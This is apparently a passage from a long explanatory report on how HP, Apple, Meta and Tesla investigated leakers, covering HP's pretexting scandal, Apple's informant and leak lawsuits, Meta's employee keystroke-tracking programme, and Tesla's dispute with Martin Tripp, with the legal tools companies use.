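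HP tried to find out who was telling reporters about its board's discussions. Its first inquiry, from April to August 2005, failed. The company began a second after new leaks in January 2006, and investigators named a director, George Keyworth, as the source.

Hewlett-Packard's investigators relied heavily on pretexting, the use of deception or impersonation to obtain someone's personal records. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the targets included nine journalists, two employees and seven current or former directors, as well as some of their families. An outside investigator's firm ordered phone records from a contractor, Action Research Group, which got them from still smaller firms. One file held three pages of calls that Dawn Kawamoto, a reporter at the news site CNET, made throughout January 2006. The contractors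 invoked their right not to incriminate themselves when the committee asked how they had obtained the records.

Phone records work much like access logs. They can show that a director called a reporter shortly before an article appeared, but not what they said. HP had only a handful of directors, so even weak evidence could narrow the list quickly. But to search this way, the investigators had to collect private information about many people who had leaked nothing.

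The sting targeted Kawamoto. HP's investigators invented "Jacob", a disgruntled senior executive who claimed to be "an avid reader of your columns". Jacob would email her a tip with an attachment containing a tracer, software meant to show HP where she forwarded the tip. The investigators hoped she would send it to Keyworth for comment, according to the Washington Post's account in Talking Biz News' *WaPo* (2006). Unlike a canary trap, this plan required only that the reporter consult her source, not that the source leak again.

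It is unclear how much the fake tip helped identify Keyworth, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2006) says that HP's inquiry as a whole revealed him as the source.

The investigators also followed people, searched through rubbish and discussed placing spies in newsrooms. The Honolulu Advertiser describes a document in which one of HP's investigators warned superiors that the methods were possibly illegal, but the inquiry continued. At HP at least, putting lawyers in charge did not prevent abuse. Kevin Hunsaker, the lawyer who ran the inquiry day to day, was also in charge of business ethics and reported to the general counsel, Ann Baskins.

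The executives disagreed about what they had known. Patricia Dunn, who chaired the board, testified that she was repeatedly assured that the inquiry was lawful. She also testified that the investigators had obtained her own phone records. InternetNews' *Dunn Distances Herself from HP Probe Tactics* reports that the chief executive, Mark Hurd, admitted approving an email with false information but did not recall approving the tracer. One HP lawyer told Baskins in an internal email that Hurd was "on board with the plan", according to Pinsent Masons. Hurd had also received a report in March 2006 that discussed pretexting, but he told the committee that he had not read it.

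Dunn, Baskins and Hunsaker all left HP, and the company settled with the state of California. Prosecutors charged Dunn and four others, but a judge dismissed the case against her in 2007. Congress also made it a federal crime to obtain phone records by pretexting, which removed the uncertainty that HP's lawyers had relied on.

Dunn told the committee that such tactics "may be quite common" at other companies, according to the Las Vegas Sun, but she had an obvious reason to say so. Her remark is not evidence about any particular company, and there is no good public evidence that Apple, Tesla, Facebook or Amazon has used pretexting to find a leaker. HP's case does show that senior people at a respected company could approve these methods, or fail to ask about them, while considering the inquiry routine.

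### Apple's informant

Apple has taken help from people who trade its secrets. Andrey Shumeyko, who never worked for the company, belonged to a loose online community that trades leaked Apple software, documents and stolen prototypes, and he advertised such material himself. In 2020 he also began giving Apple information about other members.

Vice's *Apple’s Double Agent*, which its technology site Motherboard published in 2021, describes how this worked. That May, Shumeyko emailed Global Security with information about the leak of an early version of iOS 14, the iPhone's operating system. An Apple employee asked for his number on a messaging app and said the company would assign someone to contact him. Over nearly a year, he supplied names, phone numbers and other details of people who sold or collected prototypes. He also gave Apple information about journalists' contacts and about Apple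 staff who were leaking. His contact thanked him and asked for more.

Shumeyko also alleged to Apple that an employee in Germany was offering to sell access to an internal account. The employee later told Shumeyko that Apple had dismissed him. Shumeyko came to regret the tip, saying it felt as though he had "ruined someone for no good reason". Apple never told him what it had done with his tips, so there may have been other evidence against the employee. One person on a list he had sent to Apple later received a letter from the company's lawyers.

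There is strong evidence that Shumeyko had a relationship with Apple. Motherboard examined the technical headers of the emails, found that the replies came from Apple's servers, and viewed the later chats. Apple declined to comment. Most of the evidence for what the relationship achieved comes from Shumeyko, so it is much weaker.

He was also a risky informant. He repeatedly asked for money, so he had a reason to make his tips sound valuable. Apple's contact was noncommittal and never paid him. While still helping Apple find leakers, the informant became frustrated and gave the website 9to5Mac Apple information he had obtained from the employee in Germany. He then apologised to Apple, which kept talking to him. The contact told him to consult the company before publishing anything else.

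Shumeyko told Braue (2021), in *Former Apple Informer Spills On "Toxic" Relationship*, that he decided to go public after Apple's lawyers made a copyright claim that got him removed from Twitter. By then he had shown others in the community that he, one of their most trusted members, had been reporting on them. One told Motherboard that people would become more suspicious and less willing to talk about leaks. That might reduce the trade a little, but it would also make it harder for Apple to recruit another informant.

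### The story of Apple's fake projects

There is much less evidence for a more famous story, that Apple gives new engineers fake products to work on so that it knows whom to blame if details leak. This would be an elaborate canary trap that uses a whole project instead of a single piece of false information.

The story seems to have come from a remark at a LinkedIn event. Time treated it as confirmation by a man who claimed to be a former Apple engineer. But he said only that a friend "works on, or did work on fake products, I'm sure", and he sounded unsure even about that.

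Time also attributed the claim to Adam Lashinsky's book about Apple. Lashinsky's own text in Fortune describes the more ordinary practice of hiring people into "dummy positions" whose details they learned only after joining. These were real jobs with false descriptions, which a reader could easily mistake for fake jobs.

Don Melton, who spent more than ten years at Apple as a manager and then a director, denied the story. In *Regarding fake projects and loyalty tests*, Melton (2013) wrote that he had never assigned anyone to a fake project or heard of anyone at Apple doing so. He added that Apple tried hard to avoid duplicating work, so paying good engineers to do something useless would make no sense. Melton is plainly loyal to Apple, and he could not have known about every team in such a compartmented company. But his first-hand denial is better evidence than a stranger's guess about a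 friend, and the story should be treated as unfounded unless someone who worked on a fake project comes forward.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta introduced the Model Capability Initiative, which collected keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and browsing activity from employees in the United States. This monitoring could have recorded far more than an access log does, although Meta's stated reason for it was unrelated to leaks. The company wanted the data to train AI agents, software that can carry out computer tasks by itself. Its announcement said AI models were good at coding but still struggled with features such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Zuckerberg defended the programme, saying AI models "learn by watching really smart people do things", according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

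At first Meta employees could not opt out of the tracking, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against it. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training their own replacements. In June Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time, but opponents said this was not enough.

Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, after an engineer discovered that the programme's data was accessible across the company. The exposed material included private conversations, information about performance, and transcriptions, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). Meta said it had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed the data. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta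 had not ruled out bringing it back. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

There is no public evidence that Meta used the data to look for leakers, but such data could help find them. An access log might show that an employee opened a document at 4 pm, while a keystroke record could show what they typed to a reporter at 4.10 pm, even in a personal account on a work laptop. A company that stored keystroke records for another purpose would already have them when a leak occurred. It would also have a large new collection of secrets to protect, and Meta failed to keep the data it collected from its own staff.

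In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its layoffs. They allege that it used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to target people on medical or parental leave, according to *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026). Their allegations concern how Meta chose people for layoffs, not how it looks for leakers.

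## What did Tesla do to Martin Tripp?

Tesla used most of these methods against Martin Tripp in 2018: access logs, a device search, a long interview and, later, an informant. This is the best-documented leak hunt at any of the four companies because Tesla sued Tripp, he countersued, and both sides had to give a judge their emails and sworn statements. The main record is *Tesla, Inc. v. Martin Tripp*, a September 2020 ruling in which Judge Miranda Du of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada set out the undisputed facts. Police records and Bloomberg Businessweek, whose reporters saw a transcript of Tripp's interview, provide much of the rest.

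### Tripp's complaints and the leak

Tripp, a former US Navy electronics technician, joined the Gigafactory in October 2017 and signed several confidentiality agreements. The plant makes batteries and drivetrains for the Model 3, and later that year Musk announced that Tesla would build 5,000 of the cars a week. Tripp soon decided that his assembly line was wasting far too much material. He argued with colleagues, complained to his managers and emailed Musk twice.

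The court record shows that Musk answered Tripp at least once, writing that getting scrap below 1 per cent at one stage of production "needs to be a hardcore goal". This contradicts Bloomberg Businessweek's report that Musk did not reply, and Tripp's later claim that everyone he told had answered "Yeah, whatever". Musk evidently agreed that scrap mattered, but Tripp did not think Tesla was doing enough about it.

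Tripp's managers had also disciplined him at least three times for conflicts with colleagues, most recently on 25 May 2018. Two days later he emailed several reporters and asked them not to name him. He wrote that the factory produced much more scrap than Tesla had disclosed, that the company was further from its production target than Musk had said, and that Musk's changes to speed up the work had caused safety problems such as smoking batteries. Linette Lopez of Business Insider replied.

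By then Tripp had queried Tesla's internal software, turned the results into charts, photographed the inside of the factory with his own phone, and sent files to his personal email and cloud storage.

Lopez's first article appeared on 4 June, the day before Tesla's annual shareholder meeting. She reported that Tesla was scrapping or reworking 40 per cent of the raw material at the Gigafactory, and her source put the cost at $150 million. Tesla replied that high scrap rates were normal early in a new manufacturing process. On 6 June Lopez published a second article, about new robots at the plant that were not yet working.

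### The inquiry

Musk sent investigators, including Nicholas Gicinto, to find the source of the two articles. They searched the audit logs of Tesla's manufacturing software for anyone who could have supplied the details in them. They correctly identified Tripp, who, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, was the only person who had looked up the exact information in the first article.

The investigators still did not know what else Tripp had taken. Tesla asked him and a few colleagues to hand in their laptops, supposedly for a routine update but actually for a forensic examination. Asking several people presumably made the request look less suspicious. Sean Gouthro, the plant's security manager, also sent a plainclothes guard to the assembly floor to watch Tripp.

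When Tripp arrived on 14 June, a human resources representative took him to a conference room where Gicinto and Jacob Nocon were waiting. The two investigators spent two and a half hours on friendly questions about his safety complaints. They kept mentioning the Business Insider article but did not ask whether he was the source. Then they told him nobody else had looked up the numbers. Tripp had at first denied being the source, but he now admitted it and said he had known he was not allowed to share the information. He denied taking bribes and said he had given the material to nobody else.

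The interview lasted almost six hours, and the investigators questioned him again the next day. Towards the end of the first session, they told him that what he had done was "not even close to anything bad", and one of them complimented his guitar playing after he showed them a video. They may only have wanted to keep him talking, so these remarks are poor evidence of what they thought. Three days later, Musk gave the company a very different account of what he had done.

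Musk received the results over the weekend. At 11.55 pm on Sunday 17 June, he emailed all of Tesla's employees to say that one of them had carried out "extensive and damaging sabotage". Without naming Tripp, he wrote that the person had made direct changes to the manufacturing software and sent sensitive data to "unknown third parties". He also wondered whether there was more to it, and listed groups that wanted Tesla to fail, including oil companies, rival carmakers and short-sellers, who bet that a share price will fall. Tesla fired Tripp on 19 June and sued him the next day.

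### The shooting tip

On the morning of the lawsuit, Tripp told Musk by email that Musk had "what's coming to you" for lying to the public and investors. Musk took this as a threat. Tripp replied that he had "never made a threat", according to NDTV's *Lawyers of Elon Musk's Tesla said Martin Tripp was disgruntled*, and each man called the other a horrible human being. Tripp forwarded part of the exchange to a Guardian reporter.

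That afternoon someone claiming to be a friend of Tripp's rang a Tesla call centre in Las Vegas with a warning, which Tesla's security staff passed to the police and to Musk. The warning became more specific as Tesla repeated it. The table draws on the court's ruling and a ten-page police report described in Bloomberg's *Tesla's Phantom Shooter*.

| When (2018) | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
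| 20 June, 1.40 pm | Caller to Tesla | Tripp was "extremely volatile" and heavily armed, but the caller had never heard him directly threaten the factory |
| Later on 20 June | Musk, to the Guardian | Tesla had received a call that Tripp "was going to come back and shoot people" |
| Evening of 20 June | Tesla spokesperson, to the Guardian | A friend had said that Tripp would come to "shoot the place up" |
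| 20 June, 7.19 pm | Police, to Tesla | Tripp was not a threat |
| 21 and 22 June | Tesla's communications staff, to other reporters | The "shoot the place up" statement again |

Deputies met Tripp outside a casino in Reno, where they found him shaking, crying and unarmed. He told them he was afraid for his wife and infant son. He also said he had sold most of his guns before moving to Nevada and had recently sold the last one to a friend from work. The police concluded that he probably had no access to firearms.

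Tesla was right to report the call. It had just dismissed and sued a man who was plainly upset, and a stranger had said he was armed. The actions of Tesla's communications staff after 7.19 pm are much harder to defend. The next day Tesla gave the same warning to Fortune. *Tesla vs Former Employee Story Takes Bizarre Twist With an Alleged Threat* (Reisinger, 2018) printed it alongside the sheriff's finding that there was "no credible threat". Other outlets, including Newsweek, CNBC and the Washington Post, also published Tesla's statement.

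The sheriff, Gerald Antinoro, told Bloomberg Businessweek that after he had told Tesla the threat was false, the company also asked him to issue a press release playing it up. He refused. He compared the episode to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on.

Nobody has publicly identified the caller. Tesla said it did not know who made the call. Antinoro said he stopped investigating when Tesla would not make available a colleague of Tripp's who might have made it. Tripp suggested to the police that Musk could have been behind the call, but there is no evidence for that.

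### What Gouthro alleged

The police and court records contain little about how Tesla watched Tripp. Most allegations about the surveillance come from Gouthro's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and his interviews. He said investigators had hacked into Tripp's phone, had him followed and misled the police about the surveillance. He also said Musk knew that Tripp had not hacked or sabotaged anything.

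The police report, which dates from months before Gouthro fell out with Tesla, gives some independent support to his claim that Tesla had Tripp followed. Gouthro says he asked private investigators to find Tripp on 20 June, that they reached the casino before the police did, and that his boss told him not to tell the police about them. According to the report, Gouthro rang the deputies that afternoon to say that Tripp had been seen at a supermarket. Later he correctly guessed where they had arranged to meet Tripp, although they had not told him, and explained that "little birds sing". He clearly had a source he did not want to name to the police, most likely the private investigators.

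The evidence for phone hacking is weaker. Gouthro was not in the interview room on 14 June, but says he saw a colleague elsewhere reading the texts and emails that Tripp was sending during breaks. He inferred that Tesla could read Tripp's messages in real time. Gouthro does not seem to have known how his colleague got the messages, and even if his account is accurate, Tesla could have read them without breaking into a phone. For example, they might also have been appearing on the work laptop that Tesla had examined. That is a guess, but it would make a large legal difference.

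Gouthro was also involved himself. He had sent the guard to watch Tripp, and he gave the police a "be on the lookout" flyer with Tripp's photograph. According to the police report, as quoted in a copy of a Verge article on the website techyes, he told deputies that Tesla had been "able to verify" that Tripp was armed. If the copy is accurate, Gouthro helped to exaggerate the danger. Admitting his part in the surveillance makes that portion of his story more believable, but he also stood to gain from his report, because the SEC can pay a successful informant up to 30 per cent of any fine.

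Tesla issued a general denial and attacked his record. According to Reints (2019), in *Former Tesla Employee Allegedly Corroborates Another’s Claims of Company Misconduct*, the company said he had repeatedly failed to "understand best practices in the security industry". It also said that one of its compliance lawyers had interviewed him in 2018 about some of the same issues and that he had raised none of these concerns. That is a fair point against him, although an employee might well not tell a company lawyer about problems in his own department.

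### Karl Hansen's case

Karl Hansen, who had worked under Gouthro, had made similar allegations earlier. According to Electrek, he claimed that Tesla had wiretapped and hacked employees' phones and computers, hidden from shareholders the theft of $37 million of copper and other materials, and not told the authorities about possible drug trafficking at the plant. Tesla said that some of his claims were "outright false" and that it could not corroborate others. Antinoro looked into the trafficking and theft allegations and did not find them credible.

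Hansen's case went further than Gouthro's, and he lost it. In July 2018 Tesla moved him and the other guards in his position to an outside contractor, U.S. Security Associates, but he stayed at the Gigafactory. On 3 August he emailed his allegations to Musk, and on 9 August he filed a report with the SEC. The arbitrator's award, which Sirianni (2025) reprinted in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, describes what happened next. Valerie Workman, Tesla's chief compliance officer, began to investigate his allegations within a day, but Hansen refused to meet her. On 23 August a security supervisor emailed Musk and others to warn that Hansen was a security risk. Workman then began investigating Hansen instead. She got permission to read his work emails and found that he had sent large numbers of confidential documents to journalists, his girlfriend and others. He had also deleted nearly all of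 his sent messages.

The arbitrator accepted Workman's evidence that Tesla removed Hansen from the plant for this reason and not because he had gone to the SEC. He also ruled that US whistleblower law on securities fraud did not cover Hansen's report, because the report concerned ordinary theft and drug offences.

The dates in the award raise doubt about the first of these findings. A manager at the contractor testified that Jeff Jones, Tesla's head of global security, called him on 30 August to ask for Hansen's removal, and that a bad experience Musk had had with Hansen at a gate came up in the call. Workman did not report her findings to Jones and two colleagues until 31 August, and by her account the group then decided to reassign Hansen. If both witnesses had their dates right, Jones asked for the removal before the group discussed it. Hansen's complaint, as Thomas and Collins (2024)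 summarised it in *Karl Hansen v. Elon Musk*, alleges that Musk saw him at an entrance on 30 August and demanded that he go. The arbitrator did not explain the discrepancy. Tesla may have had good grounds to remove Hansen, but it seems Musk wanted him removed before the group considered them.

A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Hansen's lawsuit in December 2024, with Judge Collins dissenting in part, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Skip Ex-Worker Whistleblower Claim Against Tesla, Musk* (2025). These decisions settled whether Tesla had unlawfully retaliated against Hansen, but not whether anyone at Tesla had hacked a phone. The contractor gave Hansen another posting at similar pay, and he resigned in January 2019 for a better-paid job, so early reports that Tesla dismissed him after a television interview were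 wrong, or at least too simple.

### Was Tripp right?

Tripp's claims were of mixed quality. The central one, that the Gigafactory was producing a lot of scrap, was at least partly true. Tesla admitted that scrap rates were high, and Musk had called for lower ones. But the $150 million figure was an estimate by Lopez's source, and Tesla disputed that the waste was abnormal for a new production line. Judge Du did not decide who was right about this.

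Tripp's safety claims were more serious and less well supported. He told CNN that Tesla had installed 1,100 damaged batteries in cars that were already on the road. Tesla said a robot had punctured some battery modules in February 2018, but that the company had discarded them. Tripp had internal data and photographs of battery parts, but a photograph of a punctured battery in a factory does not prove that Tesla later put it in a car.

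In July 2018 Tripp took these claims to the SEC. He alleged that Tesla had fitted punctured batteries, systematically reused scrap parts, and overstated its weekly Model 3 production to investors by as much as 44 per cent (Kelleher 2018, *Tesla Whistleblower Ups Ante, Making a Formal Complaint With the SEC*). Tesla called his claims "grossly exaggerated". SEC staff interviewed him for several hours that month, but their conclusions are not publicly known. The commission receives about 10,000 such reports a year and brings a case on fewer than 1 in 100, so its silence is weak evidence that he was wrong. Tesla reached its target of 5,000 cars a week in July, shortly after Tripp told reporters that it was further from the target than Musk claimed. That counts somewhat against him, though he was describing the factory in May.

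Tesla also questioned his motives, saying he was bitter about a lost promotion. His disciplinary record and his frustration at not getting a real "lead" role make that believable. But he could have been resentful and still right about the scrap, and he had complained about it internally long before he wrote to a reporter.

Tripp damaged his own credibility during the lawsuit. He repeatedly posted confidential Tesla documents on Twitter, including some that the court had allowed only the lawyers to see. In August 2020 a magistrate judge ordered him to take documents down, pay Tesla $25,000 in legal fees, and pay another $500 for each day he disclosed protected material again, according to BNN Bloomberg. His lawyers withdrew at the same hearing, so he represented himself from then on.

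An outside funder paid for Tripp's counterclaims. He insisted that the money came from "an investor" and not a short-seller, Law Commentary reports, but in the settlement he acknowledged that the funder, Cable Car Capital, was shorting Tesla's shares. Although Musk had suspected short-sellers from the start, the funding paid for a lawsuit that began after the leak, and it is not evidence that a short-seller was involved in the leak.

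### What the court decided

Tesla's claim for $167 million was the most widely reported part of its lawsuit and one of the weakest. The figure came from Jeffrey Kinrich, an expert witness for Tesla. He compared Tesla's share price when each article appeared with its price at the end of that day's trading. The price fell by 20 cents in the last 18 minutes of trading on 4 June and by 78 cents in the last 39 minutes on 6 June. Tesla had 170.52 million shares, so:

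(0.20 + 0.78) × 170.52 million ≈ $167 million

These falls were about 0.07 and 0.24 per cent of the share price. Kinrich's own analysis found that neither was statistically significant, and both had disappeared by the next trading day. He admitted under questioning that he could not conclude that the articles had caused them. Even if they had, some of the information might not have come from Tripp, and the loss would have fallen on shareholders, not the company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada threw out this part of the claim without a trial because no reasonable jury could have accepted it.

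Tesla did better on the rest. Tripp argued that he could not have broken Nevada's computer crime law, because his job gave him access to the data. Du disagreed, because the law also covers unauthorised use and Tripp had admitted knowing that he was not allowed to give the data to Lopez. On that reading, an employee can be liable for misusing a file he was allowed to open. Du also let Tesla seek punitive damages and $261,919 for the cost of its investigation. The cost of a leak hunt is rarely made public, but Tesla had a strong incentive to include as much as it could in this figure.

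Du rejected Tripp's entire defamation claim. She ruled that he had voluntarily joined a public controversy about Model 3 production, so he had to show that Tesla knew its statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. She found that he could not even show they were false. She considered "sabotage" an exaggeration, and thought the substance of Musk's email was that an employee had done something he thought could harm Tesla's reputation. She found the statements about the shooting substantially true because Tesla had received a warning, even though its staff had put quotation marks around words nobody had said.

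The ruling made Musk's statements lawful, but it didn't make them accurate. Tripp had produced his charts by writing database queries of a kind that reads data without changing the software, and Du conceded that Musk's phrase "direct code changes" was "perhaps not precisely true". Most employees who read about sabotage at 11.55 on a Sunday night would have imagined something much worse than charts about scrap.

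The case ended without a trial at the end of November 2020, when Tripp agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 in addition to the $25,000 he already owed. The $400,000 was about a quarter of 1 per cent of the claim that Du had rejected. Fortune (2020) reported that Tripp had admitted breaking trade secret law. Chiem (2020), in *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud*, more carefully reports that he did not contest Tesla's claims that he had broken trade secret and computer crime laws and his employment agreement. He received nothing for his counterclaims. The settlement also bars him from discussing his employment at Tesla, so he can no longer publicly defend what he said about the factory. By then he was living in Hungary and trying to raise $30,000 online towards the sanctions.

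### Musk's part

Musk ordered the inquiry, received its results, announced them to the staff and argued the case with reporters. He also acquired an informant, James Uelmen, a former Tesla employee and a friend of Tripp's. Uelmen emailed Musk on 20 and 21 June, and Musk wrote back. Uelmen then volunteered to text Tripp for information and passed what he learned to Gicinto, who told Musk.

After Tesla had dismissed him, Tripp texted Uelmen that Uelmen would "get some money" if he was helpful. But on 5 July Musk publicly asked Lopez whether she had paid Tripp himself for inside information, and according to Bloomberg Businessweek he also claimed on Twitter that Tripp had admitted taking bribes from her. Lopez denied it, and so did Tripp in the transcript of Tesla's own interview. Musk said under oath that he had no serious doubts about what Uelmen had reported.

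Musk had a conflict of interest, because the articles cast doubt on his production promises and Tripp had told reporters that Musk "flat out lied" to investors. A lawyer or compliance officer running the inquiry might have asked whether "sabotage" was the right word before the email went out, or stopped the press statement once the police had dismissed the threat. There is no sign that anyone at Tesla did either. Musk may not have been responsible for all of this. The communications staff sent the later statements about the shooting, and there is no evidence that he told them to.

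Musk's involvement probably sped up the inquiry, and Tesla had a confession ten days after the first article. But his involvement also gave Tripp a much larger audience. The first article had attracted little attention after a few hours, whereas Du observed that the dispute between the two men "generated its own news cycle". Reisinger's Fortune report on the supposed shooting threat, for example, also mentioned the punctured batteries.

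Musk's habit of writing to everyone himself is also a major reason so much is known. His emails to Tripp, the staff and the Guardian all became evidence in the lawsuit. If Tesla's lawyers had run the inquiry, the company could probably have kept more of its correspondence confidential under legal privilege.

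## When do companies go to court or to the police over a leak?

Companies tend to go to court when dismissing the leaker is impossible or not enough, for example because they do not know who it is, or because the person has already left and taken the information to a rival or a publisher. Dismissal is quick, whereas a lawsuit can take years and exposes the company's own conduct. Tesla, for example, had to give a judge its emails about Martin Tripp. Companies are more likely to call the police when someone sells customers' data.

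### What the company has to prove

| Legal tool | What someone has to show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The person made a valid agreement and broke it, usually causing a loss | Covers only people who agreed to it, so it rarely reaches a journalist |
| Trade-secret law | The information was valuable because it was secret, the company took reasonable steps to protect it, and the defendant took, used or disclosed it improperly | Much embarrassing information has no value to a competitor |
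| Computer-misuse law | The person entered a system, or part of one, without permission | US federal law does not cover the misuse of files a person was allowed to open |
| Private arbitration | The person agreed to arbitrate disputes and broke the agreement | Binds only the parties to the agreement |
| Criminal referral | The company needs enough evidence to interest the police; prosecutors must then prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt | The company no longer controls the case |

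Contract claims are usually the easiest to bring. Apple's employees promise to keep its secrets and to leave its documents behind when they leave the company, and a single email may be enough to show that someone broke the second promise. The company's losses from a breach are harder to prove, as Tesla found when its claim for $167 million failed.

Trade-secret law reaches further because the defendant need not have signed anything. A rival or a website can be liable if it uses or discloses a secret that it had reason to know came from someone with a duty to protect it. But the company has to prove that it guarded the secret. Apple's (2026) complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, therefore lists as evidence the precautions Apple takes against leaks, including locked buildings, guards, badge restrictions, project code names and rules for tracking scrap at suppliers' factories.

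Computer-misuse law depends on whether a person had permission to access the data. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a person with access to a database does not break the main federal law by using the database for a forbidden purpose. State laws can be broader, as Nevada's was in Tripp's case.

### Apple and the bloggers' sources

Apple's best-known attempt to find a leaker through the courts concerned an unreleased device, code-named Asteroid, for connecting a guitar or microphone to a Mac. Two websites, PowerPage and AppleInsider, described it in November 2004. PowerPage included a drawing that looked identical to one in a slide presentation Apple had labelled "Need-to-Know Confidential".

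In December Apple sued "Doe 1" and up to 24 other unknown people. It got permission to demand documents from the websites, and then from the company that hosted PowerPage's email. The publishers asked the trial court to block the demands. The court refused, saying that "an interested public is not the same as the public interest".

The California Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *Jason O'Grady et al. v. The Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (2006). The judges held that a federal law, the Stored Communications Act, prevented the email company from handing over the messages in a civil case. They also held that California's shield law protected the publishers from punishment for contempt if they withheld unpublished information, because they saw no meaningful difference between the publishers and print journalists. The judges found that the publishers also had a constitutional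 privilege to protect their sources, which a court could override only after weighing several factors.

Apple lost on the last point mainly because its leak hunt had not been thorough enough. Its investigators had interviewed 29 employees who knew about the slides, and all of them denied passing the contents to anyone outside the group. Apple had not questioned any of them under oath, which would have given them a better reason to be honest because lying under oath is a crime. Apple argued that the employees had to tell the truth or risk losing their jobs, but the California Court of Appeal pointed out that a leaker who confessed would presumably lose his job anyway.

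Apple had also searched its email servers and checked who had opened a copy of the slides on a secure server. But it did not say whether its records would show that someone had printed the file, copied it to a disc or sent it through a personal email account. A careful leaker would have avoided Apple's email because Apple could search it.

The judges worried that companies would sue invented defendants just to find out whom to discipline, and said courts should not become "a tool and adjunct of an employer's personnel department". They also rejected Apple's argument that the public can have no interest in a trade secret. They wrote that businesses sometimes hide practices that threaten a whole community, and that calling these practices confidential "cannot drain them of compelling public interest".

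That last passage goes further than the case required. The leak about Asteroid revealed a product rather than wrongdoing, and the judges said that Apple's failure to exhaust other methods was enough to decide the constitutional question. A company that had examined its logs properly and questioned its staff under oath might do better on that question. It would still face the shield law and the ban on getting messages from an email provider, but neither rule stops a company from reading what an employee sends through its own servers.

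### Lancaster, Aude and Prosser

Apple had already identified a suspect when it filed its later suits over leaks to journalists and commentators. In March 2021 it sued Simon Lancaster, a materials specialist who had left in 2019 after more than ten years. Its complaint alleged that he had used his seniority to attend meetings and obtain documents outside his job, then passed details of unreleased products to a journalist. Apple said it had found their messages on the devices he used for work. It also alleged that he had sought favourable coverage of a start-up in which he had invested, which, if true, would make him look less like a whistleblower. Little has been reported about how the case ended.

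Andrew Aude's case shows more clearly how much a work phone can reveal. Apple sued Aude, a software engineer who had worked on the iPhone's battery performance, in March 2024, about three months after dismissing him. It alleged that he had exchanged more than 1,400 encrypted messages with a Wall Street Journal reporter. Encryption protects messages in transit, but not from someone who can unlock one of the phones. According to the complaint, Aude went to the bathroom during his interview with investigators, deleted the messaging app Signal, and later admitted it.

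Most of what Apple accused Aude of leaking concerned products, including the Vision Pro headset and the Journal app. But the complaint also mentioned headcount and Apple's strategy for complying with regulations, and the public could have a legitimate interest in that strategy. No court decided whether it did, because the case ended in February 2025 with a settlement and a public apology, in which Aude called the leaks "a profound and expensive mistake". An apology made to settle a lawsuit is poor evidence of what a person really thinks.

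In July 2025, Apple sued Jon Prosser and an acquaintance of his, Michael Ramacciotti, under trade-secret and computer-misuse law. Prosser, who had never worked for Apple, runs a YouTube channel about its products. Early that year, he had shown reconstructions of the new design of the iPhone's software months before its release. Apple alleged that Ramacciotti had learned the passcode of an Apple employee's development phone, waited until the employee was out, and shown Prosser the software on a video call. Apple says an anonymous email alerted it. Apple dismissed the employee for failing to protect the phone.

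Prosser denied plotting to get into anyone's phone and said he had not known how Ramacciotti got the information. Ramacciotti admitted making the call but denied a conspiracy. In October 2025 the court clerk entered a default against Prosser because he had not formally answered the complaint. A default can lead to a judgment, but it is not a finding based on the evidence.

Apple's claim against Prosser is narrower than its claim over Asteroid, because Apple accused him of helping to obtain the secret, not only of publishing it. A ruling against him on that basis would threaten journalists less than a ruling that anyone who publishes an unreleased design is liable.

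### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple's largest current case is over secrets it says went to a rival. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. Liu was an electrical engineer at Apple for eight years before joining OpenAI in January. Tan was a vice president of product design at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

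Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop and discovered in February that a fault in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage. He wrote "LOL" to a friend who still worked there. Over several weeks he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages, and advised the friend on how to copy files without alerting the security team. Apple accuses Tan of asking job candidates to bring "actual parts" from Apple to their interviews. It also says he shared an internal document on Apple's departure procedures with people about to resign.

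Apple says this evidence came from its own devices and systems, including messages left on work laptops. But it could not search OpenAI's computers and said it had "virtually no visibility" into what had happened there. A lawsuit helps because a judge can order the other side to produce documents and answer questions under oath.

OpenAI denied the allegations in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), saying it neither had nor wanted Apple's trade secrets. It said Liu had looked at files because former colleagues kept asking him for help, and it published some of the messages. The messages show Apple employees asking him technical questions in January, February and March. In March Liu tried to introduce two of them to other Apple staff in a group chat, and one recipient replied that this was "highly irregular" and asked to leave.

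The messages weaken Apple's account of a man secretly taking its files, because Apple's own staff were treating him almost as a colleague. But they don't account for every file he allegedly downloaded, or the advice he allegedly gave his friend about the security team. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has rejected Apple's allegations that former employees misappropriated trade secrets*, citing Reuters, reports that Tan says he returned his prototypes and kept only non-confidential material, including a checklist for departing staff.

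The companies also disagree about whether Apple warned OpenAI. Apple says in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI in February and got no response. Emails that OpenAI published show that Apple's outside lawyer sent OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, a letter with a subject line about former employees keeping Apple's information. Minutes later the lawyer sent Chang a second email, meant for one of those employees, thanking him for a phone call. Chang, who had made no such call, asked Apple whether the lawyer really represented it. OpenAI says Apple told it that the companies were "resolving any issues", but the lawyer used those words in the email to describe the employee's offer to cooperate. OpenAI had some warning, though not of the specific allegations, and it says it then heard nothing for five months.

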